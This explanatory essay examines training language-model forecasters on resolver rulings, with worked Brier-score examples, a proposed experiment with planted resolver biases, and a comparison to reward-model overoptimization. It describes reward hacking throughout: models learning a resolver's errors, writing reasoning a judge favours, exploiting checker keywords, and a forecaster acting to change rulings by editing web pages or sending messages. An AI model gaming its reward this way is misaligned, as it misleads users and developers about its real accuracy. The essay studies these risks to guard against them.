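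Xu et al. describe the choice between prices and rulings as a tradeoff between variance and bias. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the tradeoff with a simulation in which early market prices have the least variance and the most bias, and final outcomes the reverse. Resolver errors can add bias to the rulings and make prices the better guide. Suppose many similar events each have a 50% chance, and the price is always five points off. With an accurate resolver, the share of yes rulings becomes the better guide after about 100 questions, when its standard error falls below five points. If the resolver's errors move the ruling probability by six points, the price remains the better guide however many rulings the model is trained on.

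In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) train a forecaster with a reward that does not depend on outcomes. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades the forecaster's searches and reasoning on up to 15 criteria, such as whether the evidence justifies a change in the probability. Serious faults, such as invented facts, result in a reward of −1. For a model already trained on worked examples, this method improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on recent Polymarket questions.

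This reward uses no rulings, so a resolver's mistakes can't enter it. The improvement also shows that a model can get better at forecasting without being rewarded for predicting a resolver. But the forecaster can now influence its reward through the reasoning the judge reads, the kind of influence that *Future-as-Label* was designed to prevent. A forecaster could learn to produce reasoning that GLM-5.2 favors, whether or not it leads to better probabilities.

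### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks properness

The standard form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adds its own distortion. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation so that every group has the same spread. When the answers are probabilities, this division breaks properness, which means that reporting an honest estimate may no longer earn the highest expected reward.

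Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts all lie close to 80%. Under both the Brier score and the log score, raising a forecast slightly lowers the score four times as much if the ruling is no as it raises the score if the ruling is yes. Yes is four times as likely, so the two effects cancel on average and the forecasts stay at 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes the two effects equal in size. Yes is still four times as likely, so training pushes the forecasts above 80%.

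Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analyse this effect for yes-or-no questions, and Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more options. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the ruling is yes, and σ₀ the standard deviation when it is no. In a large group, training moves the forecasts towards

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

instead of p. For forecasts near 80%, σ₀ is four times σ₁, and the formula gives 94%. Once the forecasts have moved to 94%, σ₀ is about 16 times σ₁ and the target moves on to 98%. The forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest probability allowed. For an event with a chance below 50%, they fall to the lowest.

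Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of questions and known probabilities. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was 75% either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the experiments by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% with the division, and 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever of the two they used as the reward.

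The division can also turn a moderate resolver bias into an extreme one. Suppose an event has a 45% chance of happening and the resolver has a false-yes rate of 20%, so the probability of a yes ruling is 56%. Ordinary training leads to a forecast of 56%, which is 11 points too high. With the division, training pushes the forecast towards 100% because the probability of a yes ruling is above 50%.

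*Future-as-Label* leaves out the division, as do Chandak and colleagues and the developers of AlphaBet and Mantic's model. Leaving it out restores the incentive to report the probability of the ruling, but doesn't bring that probability closer to the probability of the event. Levy's description of GRPO includes the division. The division does little harm when the target is a market price, because each question then has only one possible target and there are no separate yes and no rewards to rebalance. But it may explain some of the difficulty with resolved questions that Levy attributes to randomness.

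### An experiment with two biased resolvers

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a forecaster learns the habits of a particular resolver. The closest precedent is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted systematic errors in an automatic checker of arithmetic answers and observed their effect on training. Researchers could similarly plant errors in the rulings on forecasting questions, but the errors would have to depend on the question instead of the answer.

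They could start with 5,000 past questions whose true answers appear in reliable records, and choose one easily recognised topic, such as company filings, that makes up a tenth of them. A strict resolver would record "no" for 40% of the filings that were made. A lenient resolver would record "yes" for 40% of those that weren't. Both would rule correctly on everything else. If half the filings were made, each resolver would make about 100 wrong rulings, or 2% of the total, which is below the error rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their automated system.

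The researchers would then train three copies of one model on the same questions in the same order, one on the strict rulings, one on the lenient and one on the accurate. They would test all three on new questions about filings, whose outcomes people had checked by hand. If each filing had a 50% chance of appearing, copies fully adapted to their resolvers would forecast 30%, 70% and 50% respectively. Their expected Brier scores would be as follows.

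| Model trained on | Scored by the strict resolver | Scored by the lenient resolver | Scored against checked events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rulings | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Lenient rulings | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Accurate rulings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the copies had learned nothing about their resolvers, the three rows would be nearly the same. With 200 test questions, the loss of 0.04 against checked events would be about 2.8 standard errors. That is enough to detect full adaptation, but not adaptation that is much weaker. Comparing the copies' forecasts directly would be more sensitive, because they don't depend on random outcomes. Full adaptation would put the strict and lenient copies 40 points apart, so a gap of 10 points would mean they had adapted about a quarter of the way.

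The researchers could train a fourth copy on rulings with the same number of errors placed at random, to separate the effect of predictable errors from that of errors in general. They should also repeat each training run several times, since two runs on identical data can produce different forecasters. They could then make the planted habit harder to see, for instance by tying it to a phrase in the criteria instead of a topic. They could also reduce the number of wrong rulings until the effect disappears, which would give developers a rough idea of how many similar mistakes a training set can contain before a model learns them.

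A cheaper study could use the training data and model weights that Turtel and colleagues have published for *Future-as-Label*. Researchers could check several hundred of Gemini's rulings by hand, identify the topics where it often errs, and see whether training moved the model's forecasts toward those errors. The result would be harder to interpret than one from planted errors, because the model could give regulatory notices low probabilities either because Gemini overlooked some notices or because regulators are slow. Planting errors would let researchers tell these explanations apart, because the strict and lenient copies would be given the same questions and news.

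## When the difference matters

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with two biased resolvers and found that language models learn their resolver's habits. Whether this harmed anyone would depend on who used the forecasts and for what.

### A trader, a minister and a shipping company

In early December 2025, traders on Polymarket gave an 8% chance that Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire by the end of the year. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025), the ceasefire contract was the most popular of nearly 100 on the war, with $44 million in bets. A trader deciding whether to buy Yes at 8 cents needs the probability that the contract will be ruled a Yes. If UMA's voters would probably count a partial truce as a ceasefire, the trader should prefer a forecaster that has learned this.

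A defence minister planning for a war needs the probability of war. If the forecaster instead gives the probability that the question will resolve yes, the difference does harm only if it changes what the minister does. Suppose calling up reserves costs €20 million and being unprepared for a war costs €200 million, so preparing makes sense if the chance of war is above 10%. The real chance is 15%, but the forecaster enters 6% because the question's resolver usually rules no unless a government has formally declared war. The minister doesn't prepare, at an expected cost of €30 million, €10 million more than preparing would have cost. If the real chance were 40% and the forecaster entered 30%, the gap would be slightly larger, but it would do no harm because the minister would prepare either way.

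Some traders need the event probability as well. A shipping company might buy Yes contracts on a war as insurance against being unable to sail. If the war comes and the question resolves No, the company loses both its business and its stake. To judge whether the contract is good insurance, the company needs to know how likely a No resolution is if war starts. It can't work that out from the probability of war or the probability of a Yes resolution alone.

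### Forecasting one researcher's judgments

Sometimes the user wants to know what the resolver will judge. In one experiment, forecasters predicted how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for fact-checking books, would judge ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. The organisers wanted to know whether forecasters could stand in for a researcher who had too little time to check everything herself.

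Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a rough estimate of how likely it was to be true. The forecasters then predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes of research. She had time for eight of the ten claims, and the organisers picked those eight at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would judge, so they had reason to take care over all ten. In principle, the forecasters could have forecast 100 claims while she judged only a few.

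The combined forecast of nineteen people, recruited mainly through a mailing list for forecasting experiments, had a log score about as good as giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and the combined forecast of a group of paid online workers both scored about as badly as giving 5% to an event that happens. The online workers didn't know who would judge the claims, which made the judgments harder to predict. But they also put in less effort, so the comparison can't show how much knowing the judge helped.

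Asking all 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand, but most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If each forecaster cost the same, two would cost about an eighth as much as she did.

If Van Nostrand tends to distrust sweeping claims, a forecaster who took this into account was doing what the organisers had asked. A reader who wants to know about eighteenth-century Britain also has to trust her judgment. The organisers trusted it when they calculated the value of the forecasts, assuming that she was unbiased and treating the average of her final estimate as the truth. They had her spend three more hours on each of two claims and judge the others again a week later, and her answers barely changed. This shows that the forecasters had a stable target, but she could still have been consistently wrong.

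### Football scores and contested ceasefires

A newspaper that prints each team's chances in Saturday's match can ignore the resolver almost completely, since thousands of people will see the score. Ignoring the resolver is less safe for side bets, even in sport. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, mentions a bet on the colour of the drink that players would pour over the winning coach at the 2014 Super Bowl. Bettors disputed the result because the players drenched the coach twice, with drinks of different colours.

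An aid agency that wants to send a convoy once a ceasefire begins needs to know whether the shooting will stop along its route. The resolver of a forecasting question about the ceasefire has to decide whether a truce between only some of the parties counts, and whether it still counts if shelling continues. A forecaster that has learned how the resolver decides could score very well and still give the agency a poor forecast of whether the shooting will stop.

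War also produces questions whose answers no independent party can check. Rahman and colleagues describe a Polymarket contract on whether a US strike had destroyed Iran's nuclear facility at Fordow. Each country reported a different outcome, and no neutral party could visit the site. A resolver in this position can only choose which report to believe, and a forecaster trained on many such rulings would learn which governments the resolver tends to believe.

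In other disputes, users want to know different facts. After Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, while international media and election monitors said that his opponent, Edmundo González, had received more votes. An oil company might care mainly about who would govern, while an election monitor might care mainly about who had received more votes. A forecast that correctly predicted which candidate Polymarket would rule the "winner" could still give one of them the wrong answer.

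### A habit that fails under another resolver

Some questions depend almost entirely on a choice by the resolver. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) encountered one in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, where they tested a betting strategy by letting Google's Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. One contract, titled "What will be the top AI model this month?", would resolve yes if a particular version of Claude was "the top-ranked AI model" on the morning of 30 April. The rule didn't specify which ranking.

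Gu and colleagues point out that well-known leaderboards can disagree on the same day, so the outcome would depend on which one Kalshi chose. They therefore excluded the contract and wrote to Kalshi about contracts like it. Later monthly versions of the contract name the LM Arena leaderboard.

Suppose two platforms offer such a contract without naming a source, and each always resolves it with a different ranking. The model is likely to lead the first platform's ranking and trail in the second's, so the chance of a yes ruling is 90% on the first platform and 10% on the second. A forecaster that has learned the first platform's habit enters 90% there, for an expected Brier score of 0.09. One that knows nothing about the rankings enters 50% and has an expected score of 0.25. If a developer then uses the first forecaster on the second platform, its 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.73.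 Learning the habit improves the expected score by 0.16 on the first platform and worsens it by 0.48 on the second, so it does more harm than good if over a quarter of the questions come from the second.

A forecaster trained to predict one AI model's rulings may be less accurate when a different resolver decides the questions. This can happen when a company sells the forecaster to customers on several platforms, or when a developer stays on one platform but replaces the AI resolver with a newer model that applies the criteria differently.

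### Why the resolver matters more to a skilled forecaster

A poor forecaster can improve its score more by learning about the world than by studying the resolver. Let w be the average squared distance between its forecasts and the event probabilities, and g the average squared distance between the event probabilities and the ruling probabilities. If the forecaster's mistakes about the world are unrelated to the resolver's errors, its average Brier score is w + g worse than the best possible one. Better knowledge of events can remove w, and the remaining share of the possible improvement, g/(w + g), requires knowledge of the resolver.

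The table assumes a resolver that gets 5% of questions wrong. For events with a 90% chance of happening, it uses the gains calculated earlier, which were 0.0016 for scattered errors and 0.008 for errors confined to a recognisable fifth of the questions.

| Forecaster's average squared error about events (w) | Resolver's share, scattered errors | Resolver's share, errors on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
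| 0.05 | 3% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 44% |
| 0.002 | 44% | 80% |

A developer whose model is in the top row should spend money on better news search. For a model in the bottom row, studying the resolver could bring a larger gain than better search, and training would reward it even if the developer didn't intend it.

Differences of this size now separate leading models. Gu and colleagues compared past forecasts from 18 models with the market prices at the time. Some were the same model with different prompts. Five of the 18 beat the market on the Brier score, the best by 0.0076.

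Some of a skilled forecaster's advantage comes from reading the criteria closely. In the live test, Gemini considered a contract on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. Yes was trading at 66 cents amid heavy news coverage of an order on treatments for mental illness. Gemini cut its forecast from about 77% to 31% because the president had signed that order on 18 April, a day too early to count. It bought No at 37 cents, and five days later No cost 99 cents. Anyone interested in that week's orders would have found this forecast useful. But Gemini's trades could have been just as profitable if it had instead learned that Kalshi's staff often misread dates.

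The resolver's share may not keep growing, because resolvers may also improve. If developers use stronger models to resolve questions as well as to forecast, resolvers should make fewer plain mistakes, and g would shrink along with w. Stronger models would help less with vague wording, and they would still have been unable to inspect Fordow.

### Why a good test score can hide the problem

Developers usually test a forecaster on questions it hasn't seen, often from a later period than the training questions. This catches a model that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned the resolver's habits if the same resolver decides the test questions, because knowing those habits still improves the model's score.

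Suppose a developer compares two models, one that always enters the event probability and one that always enters the ruling probability. The resolver's errors fall on one question in five, as in the table. The second model's forecasts of events will be worse by 0.008 on average, but its test score will be better by the same amount, so the developer will keep it.

A calibration check has the same problem. The second model looks perfectly calibrated because 70% of the questions it puts at 70% resolve yes. The first model looks overconfident because, on the questions where the resolver errs, only 70% of those it puts at 90% resolve yes. A developer who adjusts the first model's probabilities to fit the rulings will move them away from the event probabilities, even though the model had learned nothing about the resolver.

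Paleka and colleagues found that question sets generated from news articles often contain shortcuts, partly because the news seldom covers dull events that didn't happen. On one set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right. These shortcuts come from how questions are written rather than how they are resolved, but a model that learned either kind of pattern would seem better at forecasting than it is on a test from the same source as its training data.

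Profits from trading with real money depend on rulings, as they do for Polymarket's traders, so neither Gu and colleagues' proof about trading profits nor the live test shows how well a forecaster predicts events when the rulings differ from them. The proof shows that a forecaster whose expected score beats the market's under a strictly proper rule can turn this advantage into an expected profit, provided the size of each bet matches the scoring rule and the bets don't move the price too much. Under the Brier score, the size of each bet is proportional to the difference between the forecast and the price. In the live test, Gemini turned $200 into $360.67, and earned 24.2% if its three best and three worst trades are left out.

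Researchers also tend to remove the questions that would show whether a forecaster is predicting the event or the ruling. Besides the contract on the top AI model, Gu and colleagues filtered out contracts with ambiguous criteria in advance. That is sensible in a test of a betting strategy, but it leaves mostly contracts whose ruling matches what happened. Even an unfiltered test would include few disputes. About one Polymarket contract in 500 goes to a vote, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two.

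### When a forecaster can change the ruling

A forecaster that can influence the resolver may improve its score by making its forecast come true. Suppose the resolver reads the forecast before deciding, and every ten points added to the forecast add six points to the chance of a yes ruling. A forecast of 60% leads to a 60% chance of yes and an expected Brier score of 0.24. Raising the forecast to 100% overstates the forecaster's confidence, since the chance of yes rises only to 84%, but it improves the expected score to 0.16, the best available.

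The incentive to distort a forecast is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the resolver. If a ten-point change in the forecast shifts the probability of a yes ruling by three points, the best-scoring forecast is about 68%. If it shifts that probability by more than five points, the best-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100%.

The organisers of the experiment with Van Nostrand tried to keep the forecasts from influencing her judgments. Before she judged the claims, they gave her the forecasters' sources and arguments without the predictions, though they acknowledged that the arguments alone could still make the forecasts self-fulfilling. She saw the predictions after reaching her final estimates and did not change any of those estimates, but eight claims are too few to show that such forecasts have no influence.

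Published forecasts are harder to keep from a resolver, because an AI resolver that searches the web for evidence may find them. Rahman and colleagues warn of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and also settle the markets. They also discuss a design in which a market settles on an outcome once its contract has traded above 99 cents for a set time. Traders could then buy and sell a losing contract among themselves above that price until it paid a dollar. Rahman and colleagues consider such a rule too fragile to use on its own.

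A forecaster may also have a vote on the ruling, as UMA token holders with bets on a disputed market do. Or somebody may alter the source named in the criteria. Polymarket relied on an interactive map of the war in Ukraine, published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, for a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. On 15 November the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't taken place. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the advance vanished from the map after the contract resolved.

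ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised for it. ISW said the edit was made on the night of 15 November, Eastern time, while 404 Media reported that it was made that morning. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, traders had put $1.3 million into the contract, and some stood to profit by up to 33,000%. A profit that large means paying about 0.3 cents for a contract that pays a dollar. Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared.

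Under the criteria, a brief edit to ISW's map was enough for the question to resolve Yes. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21?* reproduces the rules of a similar contract with a later deadline. Russia would count as having captured the town's intersection if any part of it was red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

The public evidence doesn't establish why the editor changed the map or whether they had placed a bet. Whatever the reason, the ruling was wrong, and a forecaster who had correctly given the capture a very low probability would have received almost the worst possible Brier score. A model trained on Polymarket's rulings would learn that the capture had happened.

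In another case, bettors tried to change a news report and failed. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, under rules that excluded intercepted missiles. Fabian (2026) describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* how people who had apparently bet on No asked him to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. When he left the report as it was, one of them threatened him and his family and wrote of losing $900,000. Another bettor offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the report.

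Reporters from *The Washington Post* reviewed one of the threats, according to their article in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian didn't change his report.

An AI forecaster trained only on past questions can't change their rulings, so it gets no reward for trying. Training on questions that are still open removes this protection if the model can act before the ruling, for instance by sending messages, publishing articles or editing public web pages. Hiding the forecast from the resolver would not be enough in that case, because the model could still change the evidence the resolver reads. The people who wrote to Fabian tried to do this without any contact with the resolver.

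## Comparison with reward-model overoptimization

Developers usually train chatbots without this protection, because a chatbot's grade depends on what it writes. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. They then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. These scores are a proxy reward, a measured substitute for what the developers want. At first, the answers improve as their scores rise. If training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

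Learning a resolver's mistakes resembles reward-model overoptimization because the forecaster's measured score improves while its forecasts of events get worse. But a forecaster that only reports a probability can't search for answers its resolver overrates, the way a chatbot can with a reward model, and this limits how much damage the resolver's mistakes can do.

### The gold score rises and then falls

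Measuring overoptimization directly would require people to judge a very large number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

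They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy scores change the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n sampling this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average gold score followed these curves:

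Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain over the original model, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's faults lower it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation of the gold score when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

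One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, however. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about potholes highest, and the gold model scored that sentence slightly above "A sponge", so the gold model can also score a wrong answer above the right one.

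Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one by treating optimization as choosing from random draws. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so a larger choice helps, but more and more slowly. The data set a second limit. A set of M comparisons contains information about at most 2M answers, and a developer has no basis for choosing among the rest. In the simplest version of their model, where every answer suits every prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most

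√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

standard deviations, where K is the divergence that the developer allows.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, though ln M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theoretical ceiling rises by only 37% over that range. The new result therefore turns a general warning against too much optimization into a rule for how much the data can support. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. The formula limits the possible gain, but doesn't predict how far the gold score falls when a developer optimizes too much.

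### The same curve for a forecaster

Each part of this setup has a counterpart in forecasting.

| Training against a reward model | Training a forecaster on rulings |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Resolver |
| Proxy reward | Score against the ruling |
| Gold reward | Score against the event |
| Written answer | Probability |

In the earlier worked case, every event has a 90% chance of happening and the resolver always reverses the answer on a recognisable 5% of questions. Suppose the forecaster starts by entering 50% everywhere, then learns about the world, and finally learns which rulings are reversed. The table gives its expected Brier scores (lower is better).

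| Stage | Forecast on ordinary questions | Forecast on reversed questions | Score against events | Score against rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Learning about the world | 70% | 70% | 0.130 | 0.146 |
| World learned | 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| Learning the reversals | 90% | 50% | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Reversals learned | 90% | 10% | 0.122 | 0.090 |

The score against events improves to 0.090 and then worsens to 0.122, while the score against rulings improves at every stage. A developer who sees only the rulings has no reason to stop at the stage in the third row.

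Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Turtel and colleagues leave this penalty out when they train forecasters, because it would reduce forecast quality to keep the model similar to the original. That is a good reason when the rulings are accurate, but without the penalty the model may learn reversals faster.

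In the toy example, the final forecaster keeps 80% of the improvement in predicting events that it had made by the third row. On the best-of-n curve, however, enough optimization removes the whole gain and then makes the answers worse than the original model's.

The fall also depends on the order of learning. Suppose the forecaster learns to predict events and the resolver's errors at the same pace, moving from 50% towards 90% on the ordinary questions and from 50% towards 10% on the reversed ones. Its score against events improves to 0.1204 and then worsens to 0.122, a change far too small to notice in a test. It ends up with the same forecasts as when it learns about the world first, so a developer who sees no peak in the event score can't conclude that the forecaster hasn't learned to predict the resolver. Learning about the world first seems more likely when reversed questions are rare,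 because the ordinary ones provide most of the training signal.

Scattered errors in rulings don't make the forecaster less accurate as it trains. If an event has a 90% probability and every ruling has a 5% chance of being wrong, the forecaster moves from 50% to 86%, getting closer to the event probability with every step but stopping four points short. Gao and colleagues describe a similar effect for reward models, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. They call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but doesn't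 fall.

They attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on short answers may learn to treat extra length as a sign of quality, and then keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are too long.

A forecaster's score against events falls for a different reason. The forecaster gets better at recognising the resolver's mistakes, which stay the same throughout because training on past questions doesn't change the questions.

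More data therefore has a different effect in the two cases. In the reward-model experiments, the gold model labels the comparisons, so training a proxy on more comparisons generally brings it closer to the gold model. More rulings from the same resolver bring a forecaster closer to the ruling probability and make the resolver's rarer habits easier to detect. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, which changed about a third of the preferences, and the highest gold score still grew in roughly the same way. But those errors were most common when the answers were similar in quality, and they didn't consistently favour any recognisable kind of answer.

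The closest counterpart to a biased resolver is a human judge who prefers the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out of their experiment, but they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Imitating the human judges more accurately would not have fixed the problem, just as predicting a resolver more accurately doesn't correct its rulings.

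### Why the damage has a limit

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues record every answer before training begins and reward the forecaster based only on the probability it gives, which must be between 0.1% and 99.9%. The reward follows one fixed curve if the recorded answer is yes and another if it is no, and the forecaster can't change which curve applies. By contrast, a chatbot can write a practically endless variety of responses, and if the reward model badly overrates some of them, training can find them.

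A perfectly trained forecaster reports the ruling probability r instead of the event probability p, which worsens its Brier score against events by the average of (r − p)², or 0.032 in the worked case. Further training on the same rulings does not increase this loss.

The resolver's error rate gives a simpler limit on the extra loss. If questions that look alike to the forecaster have a chance ε of a wrong ruling, r and p can't differ by more than ε, so the extra loss on those questions is at most ε². Because ε² is never larger than ε, the average extra loss over all questions is at most the overall share of wrong rulings. A resolver that gets 5% of rulings wrong can therefore worsen the event score of a perfectly trained forecaster by at most 0.05. The extra loss reaches that limit only if the resolver reverses every answer in a recognisable group of questions and the forecaster could otherwise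 have been certain of those answers.

A reward model's error rate provides no such ceiling. Suppose a reward model is right about 99% of the answers a chatbot gives before training but overrates the other 1%. Training will make the overrated answers more common, and they may eventually make up most of the output. A forecaster, by contrast, can't make the reversed questions more common. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to cause an "unbounded loss of utility" under unlimited optimization, and their fitted curves have no lower bound, although their experiments covered only a limited range.

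The limit on the damage to a forecaster's accuracy assumes that training leads it to report the ruling probability, r. The standard form of GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, can push forecasts past r. In the earlier example, the event probability is 45% and the ruling probability is 56%. Reporting 56% instead of 45% worsens the expected Brier score against events by 0.012, but the division pushes the forecast towards 100%, which would worsen the score by 0.30.

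The ceiling also applies only to the Brier score. Suppose notices appear in a government register half the time, but the resolver never finds them. When scored against what happened, a forecaster that gives each notice a 0.1% chance does worse than one that gives it 50%, by about 0.25 on the Brier score and about 2.8 nats on the log score.

A small loss in score can also mean a large loss for the reader. The defence minister who saw a forecast of 6% when the chance of war was 15% lost €10 million on average, although the extra Brier loss on that forecast was only 0.0081.

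Some forecasters produce more than a number. Ye and colleagues subtract points from AlphaBet's reward for badly formatted answers and for calls to tools that don't exist. These penalties depend on what the model writes, but a valid answer incurs none. Ye and colleagues prove that the penalties don't change the best forecasting strategy, provided a model can pass all the format checks while forecasting as well as possible.

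The free-text forecaster that Chandak and colleagues trained is more exposed, because a small language model grades its answers. The reward combines accuracy with a version of the Brier score, which is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer matches the recorded one and −q² otherwise, where q is the probability the forecaster assigns to its answer. If the forecaster found wording that the grader always accepted, it could claim 100% confidence and earn the maximum reward on every question, regardless of what happened. The ceiling based on the resolver's error rate would then no longer apply. Chandak and colleagues found that the small grader agreed with a larger one about 97% of the time, which suggests that few answers exploited a weakness in only one of them.

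These cases show why a fixed scoring formula isn't enough protection, even though it isn't a learned proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The more important protection for a forecaster is that nothing it writes can change the ruling.

### How faulty checkers affect training

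Researchers have studied imperfect graders most closely in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted different mistakes in the checker. The table shows the share of new sums that the models got right on a single attempt.

| Mistake planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
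|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the correct answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random mistakes by the checker mostly delayed learning, but when it rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo still finished well below its result with an error-free checker. When the checker accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", the models improved for a while and then stopped, because the checker was already accepting nearly everything they wrote.

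Accepting the word "python" led to collapse. The models wrote imitation computer code and made up its output, in one case giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. With "Certainly", by contrast, they usually kept their correct working and just added the word at the start. Rewarding a word therefore did more harm when the answers containing it were usually worse than the others.

The checker's error rate before training predicted the result poorly. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either above or below, it accepted half as many and made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse.

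In forecasting, too, a resolver that makes fewer mistakes can move the probability of a yes ruling further from the probability of the event. If an event has a 50% chance and both of the resolver's error rates are 10%, the probability of a yes ruling is also 50%. If the resolver stops ruling no on events that happened but still rules yes on 10% of those that didn't, it makes half as many mistakes, but the probability of a yes ruling rises to 55%.

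*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies on faulty graders, finds that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In discussing training results, it distinguishes random errors, systematic errors that a model can trigger, and systematic errors that it can't.

Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. In one study, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Errors that a model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. When one AI judge gave too much credit for phrases that introduce reasoning, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Systematic errors that a model can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

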